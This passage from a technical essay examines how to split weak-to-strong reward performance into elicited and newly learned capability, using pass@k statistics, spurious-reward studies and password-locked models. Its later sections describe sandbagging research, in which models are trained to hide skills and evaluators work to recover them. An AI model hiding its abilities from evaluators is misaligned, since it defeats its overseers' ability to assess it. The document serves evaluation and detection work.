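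The single-attempt scores are a problem for PGR, which compares expected returns. This agent trained on correct rewards, so it would be the ceiling policy in a weak-to-strong experiment. But on chained questions its expected return is lower than the initial policy's, so there is no gap to recover, even though it solved more problems in 64 attempts.

### How strong is the evidence?

An exact paired test considers only the problems that one agent solved and the other didn't. If training made no difference, each of those problems would be equally likely to be a gain or a loss, like the toss of a coin. The chance of a split at least as uneven as five to one is

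2 × (6 + 1) / 2⁶ = 0.22

so the change from 77 to 81 is well within what chance could produce. The contrast with supervised training is stronger. The reinforcement-trained agent solved nine chained questions that the supervised agent never solved, and the reverse was true of only one. The same test gives

2 × (10 + 1) / 2¹⁰ = 0.02

But this result compares two training methods, so it could arise because supervised training narrowed what the agent could do, without reinforcement learning adding anything. Consistent with this, in 64 attempts at a chained question, the base agent used about 40 different sequences of searches on average, the reinforcement-trained agent about 46 and the supervised agent only about 15. However, the supervised agent's losses against the base agent (seven lost, three gained) could be due to chance (p = 0.34).

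The mathematics problems show how much the results can change by chance. Neither training method involved mathematics, yet the reinforcement-trained agent gained three problems and lost three, the same total number of changes as on the chained questions. The supervised agent solved five more mathematics problems than the base agent, a larger difference than the one that supports the main claim.

Pooling the comparison and chained questions gives 10 gains and two losses (p = 0.04). This is some evidence that reinforcement learning increased the number of questions the agent could solve in 64 attempts, although the decision to pool them was made after seeing the results. The results don't support the claim that the benefit was specific to chained questions, because the counts were the same for both types.

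These tests also treat each trained agent as fixed. The study trained only one agent of each kind, and a different seed could have changed the result. In the main run, the agent solved 78 chained questions at step 850 and 81 at step 1,000, so stopping at step 850 would have reduced the gain from four questions to one.

Zhai and colleagues' own analysis of what changed points more towards elicitation than their headline does. The trained agent's searches looked much like the base agent's. On the five chained questions that the trained agent newly solved, the base agent had usually found the first relevant paragraph but then misused it, for example by picking out the wrong name or by asking the original question again. Neither agent benefited from more than about two searches. They describe training as reweighting strategies the base model already had.

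### What a limited number of attempts can miss

No finite number of failed attempts can show that a model is unable to solve a task. A model that succeeds once in 100 attempts on average still has about a 53% chance (0.99⁶⁴) of failing 64 times in a row.

| True success rate | Chance that 16 attempts all fail | 64 attempts | 1,024 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 44% | 4% | practically 0% |
| 1% | 85% | 53% | practically 0% |
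| 0.1% | 98% | 94% | 36% |

After 64 failures on a question, a success rate of up to about 4.6% is still compatible with the data at 95% confidence. Small improvements on rarely solved questions can therefore look like new abilities. Suppose training raised the success rate on 10 of the chained questions from 1% to 3% and changed nothing else. If each agent made 64 attempts per question, the trained agent would on average solve 4.5 questions that the base agent missed, and miss 0.7 that the base agent solved. That is close to the published result of five gained and one lost, even though the base agent could solve all 10.

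More attempts reduce this problem but also give the model more chances to guess correctly. Random guessing has a 99% chance of getting a four-option multiple-choice question right at least once in 16 attempts. In Zhai and colleagues' study, the supervised agent answered 67 of the 100 comparison questions correctly at least once without any searches. Many of those answers may have been guesses between the two things each question named. Even the base agent solved 67 of the chained questions with a single search, though they were meant to require two.

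Checking the reasoning behind correct answers can help rule out lucky guesses. Yue and colleagues did this by hand for school mathematics problems that a model solved in fewer than 5% of its attempts. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of its 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of its 25. On a harder competition, the base model had one for five of six problems and the trained model for four of six. Programming tests are harder to pass by luck, and the base models also overtook the trained ones on those. For an agent, the equivalent check is to read the successful episodes and see whether the agent found the facts its answer depends on. If earlier training taught the model to hide a skill, more attempts and closer reading will not reveal it.

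One sensible value for k is the number of attempts the agent makes at each question during training, which was about 80 in Zhai and colleagues' experiment. An agent with a 1% chance of success on each attempt would succeed at least once in 80 attempts 55% of the time. With a 0.01% chance, it would almost never succeed, so training would have nothing to reinforce on that question. The initial policy's pass@80 on the training tasks would therefore show how often the run could start from a success the policy already produced.

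### What a model can practically reach

Zhai and colleagues define an agent's capability as the set of problems it would solve at least once with unlimited attempts. Taken literally, that definition makes learning impossible to detect, because a language model gives almost every sequence of words some tiny probability and so would eventually solve nearly every problem.

*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (Li and Liu, 2026) proposes a more practical boundary. It defines a model's "accessible support" as the set of behaviours the model can produce within a realistic budget for sampling, search and training. Training elicits capability when it makes behaviours in this set more likely, and creates capability when it enlarges the set. The boundary therefore depends on the budget as well as the model.

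Their argument uses a standard result about reinforcement learning with a penalty for drifting away from the initial policy. If training finds the best possible policy, then

new probability of an output ∝ initial probability × e^(reward/β)

where β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and β is 0.2. Training then multiplies the odds of success by e⁵, or about 148. A success rate of 1% becomes 60%, which looks like a new skill on any ordinary benchmark. A success rate of one in a million becomes about one in 6,700, which is still useless in practice. The same training has a dramatic effect on one task and almost none on the other, and in both cases it has only reweighted what the model could already do.

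Li and Liu distinguish four situations. In the first, the model already shows a behaviour reliably, and training only has to stabilise it. In the second, the model shows the behaviour rarely, and training can make those rare successes common. In the third, the model needs to get through a series of unlikely intermediate steps, which ordinary sampling almost never completes. In the fourth, the model cannot produce the behaviour without new information. Long tasks with tools often belong to the third group, where search, rewards for intermediate steps, or feedback from the environment can help the model complete the steps.

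According to this account, the training method alone does not show whether a skill was latent or newly learned. Reinforcement learning can merely amplify existing behaviour, and imitation can create new abilities if the examples come from a stronger model or an extensive search. The point about imitation fits Yue and colleagues' finding about imitating stronger models. However, the account has no single way of measuring accessible support, and Li and Liu do not test it in experiments.

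### Combining skills the model already has

A model may be able to do every part of a task but not the whole. Wang and colleagues show how quickly errors accumulate over several steps. If a model gets each step right 30% of the time and errors are independent, it completes five steps in a row in 0.3⁵ = 0.24% of attempts. At 70% per step, it completes them in 0.7⁵ = 17%. Training that raises the rate from 30% to 70% has only improved skills the model already had, but it can make a task fairly easy to solve when the model would probably have failed all 128 of 128 attempts before.

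One test used invented forms of arithmetic, such as combining the positions of three rotors in a cipher machine. The models practised single operations and were then tested on chains of two to five. Of the chains that a model had failed in all 128 attempts before training, 22.6% reached a success rate of at least 12.5% afterwards, and the average success rate on these 22.6% was about 60%. Some Llama and Gemma models also got worse at operations they had mastered.

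By the same arithmetic, PGR can differ between single steps and whole tasks. Suppose the initial policy gets 30% of steps right, the weak-trained policy 60% and the ceiling policy 70%. PGR is 0.30/0.40 = 0.75 for single steps. For tasks with five steps, the scores are 0.0024, 0.078 and 0.168, so PGR is 0.45.

Other experiments on whether reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine separate skills have produced conflicting results. *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025) first taught a model 24 individual functions that transform a string of text. After reinforcement learning, the model could apply one function to the result of another, including in combinations it had not practised. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) later used the same functions.

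*Select and Improve* (2026) tested models on chains of three to five small algebra problems, where each result was used in the next problem. Reinforcement learning helped substantially if earlier supervised training had included chains of two, but not at all if the model had only seen the problems separately. The paper notes that this result is in tension with the string experiment.

Practising skills separately is often not enough to teach a model to combine them. In *OMEGA* (2025), models trained by reinforcement learning on two separate mathematical skills often exceeded 69% accuracy on each, but in almost all cases they failed on problems that needed both. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that practice on combined tasks also improves the individual skills, but practice on individual skills may not be enough for combined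 tasks. This matters for agents because they have to use the output of one tool to decide what to do with the next.

The kind of combination also matters. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) trained a model to write programs that simulate moving objects, with separate practice on features such as gravity and rotating boxes. The model could then combine these features in one program without further practice, perhaps because that mostly means joining pieces of code. But it solved almost no problems that required a different kind of solution, such as finding a path that repeats exactly.

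Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, used the number puzzle Countdown, in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, and sorted the solutions by the structure of the calculation. Training helped the model solve larger puzzles and use structures it had not seen before. The model learned calculations that split into two similar halves before it learned long, lopsided ones. A single pass@k for the whole test would hide these differences.

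### Measuring whole solutions and their parts separately

The conflicting results may come from models that started in different states. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) proposes two measurements before reinforcement learning begins. "Full-solution support" is how often the model produces a complete correct solution within a realistic number of attempts. "Primitive coverage" is how reliably it carries out each necessary step when told exactly what to do. Qu measures coverage by the success rate of the weakest step, because one unreliable step can spoil the solution.

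If the model often succeeds at both the individual steps and the whole task, reinforcement learning should mainly make existing solutions more frequent. If it has mastered the steps but almost never produces a whole solution, it needs to learn to combine them. If it also lacks some of the steps, it probably needs other training first. If it solves whole tasks but fails the individual steps, the evaluator has probably misjudged which steps are necessary, or the model is using a shortcut. Evaluators can also give the model the first few steps of a correct solution. If it then completes the task far more often, it likely has trouble combining the steps.

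Qu tested this with two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds 3 to the first digit, going back to 0 after 9. Applying the first and then the second to 12345 gives 23451 and then 53451. Each problem combined two to four operations, using both kinds. Three small models learned each operation on its own, and some versions also saw 100 or 300 examples of combined problems. All versions then went through the same reinforcement learning, with three seeds each, and earned a reward only if every step was correct.

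Every model in the next table carried out each of the two operations almost perfectly in isolation. The scores are for 150 new problems that combine the operations, with 64 attempts at each problem.

| Model | Combined examples | pass@1 before | pass@64 before | pass@1 after | pass@64 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 100 | 0.064 | 0.180 | 0.452 | 0.482 |
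| Gemma-3-1B | 0 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.476 | 0.500 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 100 | 0.548 | 0.633 | 0.979 | 0.991 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100 | 0.046 | 0.073 | 0.311 | 0.322 |

Without combined examples, no model solved any test problem before reinforcement learning, and two of the three learned nothing from it. With 100 examples, all three started with some ability and improved considerably. With 300, Qwen3-1.7B had a pass@64 of 0.893 before reinforcement learning, so most of its gain was in pass@1, which is the pattern expected from elicitation.

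Gemma's pass@64 on the test problems rose from 0 to 0.50 without any combined examples, but reinforcement learning probably built on rare successes the model already had. Qu found that the untrained model solved six of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts. An evaluator who looked only at the test problems would have concluded that the model had no successes to amplify, and would have taken the improvement as clear evidence of new learning.

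Testing individual steps was less useful. Some models saw the second operation only in 300 combined examples. They failed almost every direct test of that operation but solved a few combined problems that required it, and reinforcement learning then raised their pass@1 to between 0.17 and 0.40. Qu acknowledges that the experiment doesn't show that testing the steps improves on predictions made from full-solution support alone. Real agent tasks are harder to assess this way because they can have several valid solutions with different steps.

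## How can the ratio be split into an elicited part and a learned part?

No experiment can divide PGR exactly into skill that training elicited and skill that it taught, because nobody can list everything a model could already do. Experimenters can still narrow down the split by calculating PGR separately for tasks the initial policy sometimes solves and tasks it never solves, by training a policy on rewards unrelated to success, or by using a model in which someone has deliberately hidden a skill.

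### Sorting tasks by whether the initial policy ever solves them

Suppose the initial policy gets k attempts at each of 100 test tasks. It solves 80 at least once and never solves the other 20. After training, the average scores are as follows.

| Tasks | Initial policy | Weak-trained policy | Ceiling policy | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 within reach | 0.40 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| 20 beyond reach | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
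| All 100 | 0.32 | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.77 |

The weak reward did almost as well as the gold reward on the 80 tasks the policy could already sometimes solve (PGR 0.90), but achieved very little on the other 20 (PGR 0.10). The overall PGR of 0.77 hides this difference because most of the gap lies in the larger group. As when pooling separate tasks, each group's PGR is weighted by its gap, which is its number of tasks times the difference between its ceiling and initial scores. The gaps are 80 × 0.40 = 32 and 20 × 0.30 = 6, so the weights are 84% and 16%, and the overall PGR is 0.84 × 0.90 + 0.16 × 0.10 = 0.77.

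This split is meant to help readers interpret PGR, and there is no established standard for it. It is most useful for predicting how the total PGR would change with a different mix of tasks. If only 20 of 100 tasks were within reach and the scores in each group stayed the same, the total PGR would fall to 0.30.

As in the *KARL* comparison, the initial policy needs a second batch of attempts, because the batch used to sort the tasks gives a biased initial score. Suppose the initial policy succeeds in 5% of its attempts at every task, weak training changes nothing, and gold training raises the rate to 10%. The true PGR is 0. In 16 attempts per task, the initial policy will fail every attempt at about 44 of 100 tasks. If the initial score comes from the same batch, it is 0% on those 44 tasks instead of 5%. Weak training then seems to have raised the rate to 5%, for a PGR of 0.50 on tasks supposedly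 beyond reach. On the other 56 tasks, the initial score is too high, at 8.9%, and PGR is about −3.7. With a fresh batch, the initial score is about 5% in both groups and both PGRs are close to 0.

Chance can also make tasks look newly solved or newly failed, so counting only new successes is misleading. In *Weak-to-Strong Elicitation via Mismatched Wrong Drafts*, Deng (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics with correct rewards and inserted a smaller model's wrong solution to a different problem into each prompt. Deng then sampled 2,048 attempts at each problem from recent editions of the AIME, a school mathematics competition. On the 60 problems from 2025 and 2026, the trained model solved 13 that the untrained model never solved, while the untrained model solved only two that the trained model never solved. On the 30 problems from 2024, the counts were three and four.

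The prompt also affects which tasks count as beyond reach. Deng tested the untrained model in its usual chat format and the trained one in the format used for training. Switching the untrained model to the training format raised its pass@1024 from 58.4% to 64.2% on the 2025 problems but lowered it from 62.7% to 55.5% on the 2026 problems.

A newly solved task may hardly affect PGR, which depends on expected return. One of Deng's 13 problems went from a pass@1024 of 0% to 100%, but a success rate of 0.5% per attempt gives a pass@1024 of 99%, and an increase that small would barely change expected return.

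The boundary between the two groups depends on k, as it would in any test with a limited number of attempts. In the example, a larger first batch might turn up rare successes on 10 of the 20 hard tasks, which would move them to the other group. If the weak-trained and ceiling policies score 0.06 and 0.40 on those 10, and 0 and 0.20 on the other 10, the two group PGRs change from 0.90 and 0.10 to 0.82 and 0. Reporting the split for two or three values of k shows how sensitive it is to this choice.

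Even a perfect boundary would separate tasks rather than skills. If an agent solves a task once by a lucky guess and then learns a proper method during training, the split would count that gain as within reach. The gap on tasks beyond reach may also be too small for a meaningful PGR.

### Training on a reward that has nothing to do with success

A run with an uninformative reward, already mentioned as a possible floor, can also divide PGR into two parts. With U as the score of that run and the initial policy's score as the floor F,

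PGR = (U − F) / (ceiling − F) + (weak-trained score − U) / (ceiling − F)

The first term is the recovery that training produces even without useful feedback, and the second is the additional recovery from the content of the weak reward.

In the best-known experiment of this kind, Shao, Li and colleagues (*Spurious Rewards*, 2025) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model with extensive pretraining on mathematics. One run rewarded each answer at random, with a probability of one half. Another rewarded any answer that contained something in a box, the required format. A third rewarded only answers that matched a wrong solution the model often gave. A fourth used majority-vote labels, and a fifth used correct answers.

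The model started at 49.4% on the MATH-500 benchmark. The table shows its gains after 300 steps and the PGRs calculated from those gains with two floors.

| Reward | Gain in points | PGR from the initial policy | PGR from the random-reward run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format only | 13.8 | 0.47 | −0.99 |
| Random | 21.4 | 0.74 | 0.00 |
| Wrong answers | 24.1 | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| Majority vote | 27.1 | 0.93 | 0.74 |
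| Correct answers | 29.1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Random rewards recovered 74% of the gap, a PGR of 0.74. Majority voting had a PGR of 0.93, so the content of the votes added only about 0.20. The last column is much less precise than the one before it, because the runs with random and correct rewards differ by only 7.7 points on a test of 500 problems.

The control run has to train for as long as the others. At step 150, random rewards had recovered 54% of the gap and the format reward 76%. By step 300, random rewards had risen to 74% and the format reward had fallen to 47%.

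### Why random rewards helped this model

Like shuffled rewards, coin-flip rewards favour no answer over any other on average, so their effects should cancel out over time. Shao and colleagues attribute the gain to clipping, a rule that limits how far one update can change the probability of each word. A typical limit is 1.2 times the old probability. A word at 50% can therefore rise only to 60%, while a word at 85% has a limit of 102%, so the rule never stops it from rising. Because the rule restrains unlikely words more than likely ones, it can strengthen whatever the model already tends to do.

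Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, although it could not run the code. Those answers were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the others. Training with random rewards eventually raised the share of answers with code to 95.6%. Shao and colleagues also divided the accuracy gain by type of problem, much like the split by task group above. Averaged over the different rewards, 58.3% of the gain came from problems on which the model switched from plain language to code.

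With correct rewards, the model used more code at first and then less, as its reasoning in plain language improved. Shao and colleagues take this as a sign that correct rewards taught the model something.

Much of the gap closes without any training. Making the model begin its answer with a sentence about using Python raised its score by 15.0 points, a PGR of 0.52. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up from the same team, reports that a prompt unrelated to the task raised the score by 19.4 points, a PGR of 0.67. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that several papers on reinforcement learning, including the original paper, measured the starting score too low and so overstated the gains. With the Python-sentence score as the floor, the PGR for random rewards would drop from 0.74 to 0.45. Experimenters should therefore try a few simple prompts on the initial policy before measuring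 the floor.

### Other models, and the dispute about memorised answers

The effect depends heavily on the model. Shao and colleagues trained eight more models with the same rewards. Random or wrong rewards almost never helped the Llama and OLMo models, and made some of them worse. OLMo2-7B improved significantly only with correct rewards. On AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than all the models, correct rewards clearly did better than the others even for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, whose score changed by −0.4 to 4.5 points with the other rewards.

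Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, suspected that the model had seen the test problems during pretraining. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. On a benchmark published after both models, neither model completed any of the problems this way.

Wu and colleagues then trained the Qwen model on randomly generated arithmetic, which it could not have memorised. Correct rewards improved it steadily, until it did better than the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. Random rewards made training unstable and gave no reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined performance. They concluded that random rewards had helped the model retrieve memorised answers. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) supports this account by tracing the retrieval to particular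 layers of the network.

The arithmetic experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the model's familiarity with the problems, because the training tasks also differed and the correct reward gave partial credit for close answers. Long calculations may also be harder for this model than MATH-500 problems.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, argue that neither memorisation nor clipping is the main explanation for gains from random rewards. In their runs, clipping affected at most 0.2% of words, and switching it off often improved results. Random rewards also improved a Llama model that had learned from a stronger reasoning model. In one run without clipping, its MATH-500 score rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, before training became unstable. A smaller Qwen model that may also have memorised test problems did not improve in the same way.

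Chen and colleagues propose that random rewards do less damage when most of a model's attempts are already correct. In their analysis, a group of 16 attempts loses 4 units of useful signal on average if eight are correct, and 1.75 if 14 are. But the same formula gives the useful signal that correct rewards would have provided, so random rewards leave no useful signal on average in either case. The analysis can explain why stronger models train more steadily on random rewards, but not why they improve. Memorisation also remains possible for their Llama model, since they note that its base model and its teacher show signs of having seen MATH-500.

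In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of faulty rewards, Gupta and Joshi (2026) consider the cause an open question. The dispute affects how to interpret PGR because retrieving a memorised answer and bringing out a general method both count as elicitation, but only the general method will help on new tasks. Shao and colleagues say in their revised abstract that gains from random rewards on Qwen models need not reflect real improvements in capability.

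A random-reward run gives an approximate lower bound on the elicited part. Its rewards don't depend on which attempts succeeded, so any lasting improvement beyond chance has to come from what the model could already do. But if random rewards bring no gain, as with most Llama models, a correct reward may still be eliciting rare successes that random rewards could not single out. The second term in the formula therefore measures the value of the feedback, which can include both elicitation and learning.

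*Spurious Rewards* recommends such runs as a diagnostic control, and Gupta and Joshi recommend reporting both random and format-only rewards. There is less evidence for agents. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, and Gupta and Joshi found no training studies of faulty checkers for agentic tasks. Random rewards could also do more harm in long tasks, because the agent may drift away from habits it needs at every step.

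### Hiding a skill on purpose

If the experimenter knows that the model has a skill, any recovery of that skill must be elicitation. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) created such models in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* to test whether developers can find abilities that a model does not show.

1. They fine-tuned a capable model to do a task as well as possible. For coding, this was a DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters.
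2. They trained a much weaker model, usually one with 1 billion parameters, to attempt the same task.
3. They trained the capable model to imitate its own best work when the prompt contained a password, and to imitate the weak model's work otherwise.
4. They tried to recover the hidden skill without the password.

The locked model's score without the password is the floor, and its score with the password is the ceiling. Unlike most ceilings for agents, this one doesn't depend on whether a second reinforcement learning run went well.

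Some of the recovery experiments used reinforcement learning with correct rewards. In expert iteration, the locked model wrote solutions to 640 problems per round and then learned from the best 64, for 50 rounds. This recovered most of its skill at coding and at explaining errors in code. It worked less well on mathematics, where the locked model imitated a 1-billion-parameter model so poor at the subject that there were few correct solutions to reinforce. When the locked model imitated random text instead, reinforcement learning could not recover the skill at all.

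These failures help interpret a low PGR. The model had the hidden skill and the reward was correct, but the policy never showed enough of the skill for the reward to reinforce it. An experimenter who didn't know about the password could easily have concluded that the model lacked the skill.

In an experiment closer to weak supervision, Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned locked models on solutions written by Llama-7B, which were often wrong. The locked models ended up better than Llama-7B but often far below their own scores with the password. High-quality examples worked much better, and for tasks with long answers a single one was often enough to recover most of the skill.

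To apply the design to weak rewards, an experimenter could train one copy of a locked model on the gold reward and another on the weak reward. Suppose the locked model scores 0.10 without the password and 0.60 with it. If the gold-reward copy reaches 0.50, it recovers 80% of the hidden skill, and if the weak-reward copy reaches 0.45, it recovers 70%. Of the 30 percentage points the weak-reward copy fails to recover, 20 come from the limits of training and 10 from flaws in the weak reward.

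### How a locked skill differs from a natural one

Greenblatt and colleagues list several reasons why real hidden skills may be harder to recover than password-locked ones. A locked model can follow a simple rule that depends on the password, while a natural skill may be hidden for more complicated reasons. They had also trained the weak model to imitate the strong one, so even its poor attempts were useful for reinforcement learning. And the strong model had been trained specifically on the task, which may have made the hidden skill unusually easy to recover.

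The amount of data needed to unlock a hidden skill also depends on how the model learned to hide it. In a small test with simple functions, models trained with the lock from the start needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models that acquired it later through fine-tuning.

Locking can also damage the skill it is meant to hide. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) reports its locked models' scores without the password, with the password, and before any modification. If the score with the password is well below the original score, the experimenter is measuring recovery against a ceiling that is too low.

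Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026), in *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*, report a recovery ratio of the same form as PGR:

recovery = (accuracy after intervention − locked accuracy) / (honest accuracy − locked accuracy)

One study locked three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters so that they gave wrong answers to multiple-choice science questions under certain conditions. It then tried to recover the hidden skill without further training, by changing the models' internal signals at one layer while they answered. This restored the skill in 28 of 33 cases, with a median recovery of 96% on questions that were not used to find the right layer. The method failed at every layer for a fourth type of lock, which changes the internal signals throughout a range of layers. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities (2026)* applies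 a similar method to several kinds of lock, including one that hides the ability to write code.

A recovery of 96% from such an intervention doesn't mean that reinforcement learning on a weak reward would do as well. Tan and colleagues needed examples of the same model answering honestly to find the right change, and answering a single multiple-choice question demands far less from a policy than completing a long task.

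### An agent whose hidden skills are unknown

Outside such experiments, nobody has the password. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) points out that an evaluator who had it would not need to elicit anything. That study supplies the beginning of the model's response, which brings out part of the hidden skill without a password or further training. An evaluator can use similar methods on an ordinary agent, but the best score is only a lower bound on the agent's skill.

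Sorting tasks and training on random rewards both work on an ordinary agent, and using both gives more information than using either alone. Suppose that in the example with 100 tasks, a policy trained on random rewards scores 0.60 on the 80 tasks within reach and 0 on the 20 out of reach.

| Tasks | Recovery with random rewards | Added by the weak reward's content | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 within reach | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.90 |
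| 20 beyond reach | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| All 100 | 0.42 | 0.35 | 0.77 |

More than half of the recovery required no information about success, so it is probably elicitation. The 0.40 that the weak reward added on tasks within reach could be either elicitation or learning. The recovery on tasks beyond reach is the most likely to reflect new skill, but it contributes less than 0.02 to the total of 0.77. Even that could be elicitation if the agent could already solve those tasks, but too rarely for a success to appear in the first batch of attempts.

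An experimenter can use a locked model to test the training method, though not to find out which skills the agent has. They could hide a skill the agent clearly has, such as finding products in WebShop, in a copy of the agent, then train the copy on the same kind of weak reward. If the skill stays hidden, a low PGR elsewhere is poor evidence that the agent lacks other skills. If the skill returns, the method can elicit at least one hidden skill, though probably one that was easier to recover than a naturally hidden one. The copy should start with about the same success rate as the real agent has on its hard tasks, because improving a policy that succeeds once in 10 attempts is much easier than improving one that succeeds once in 1,000.
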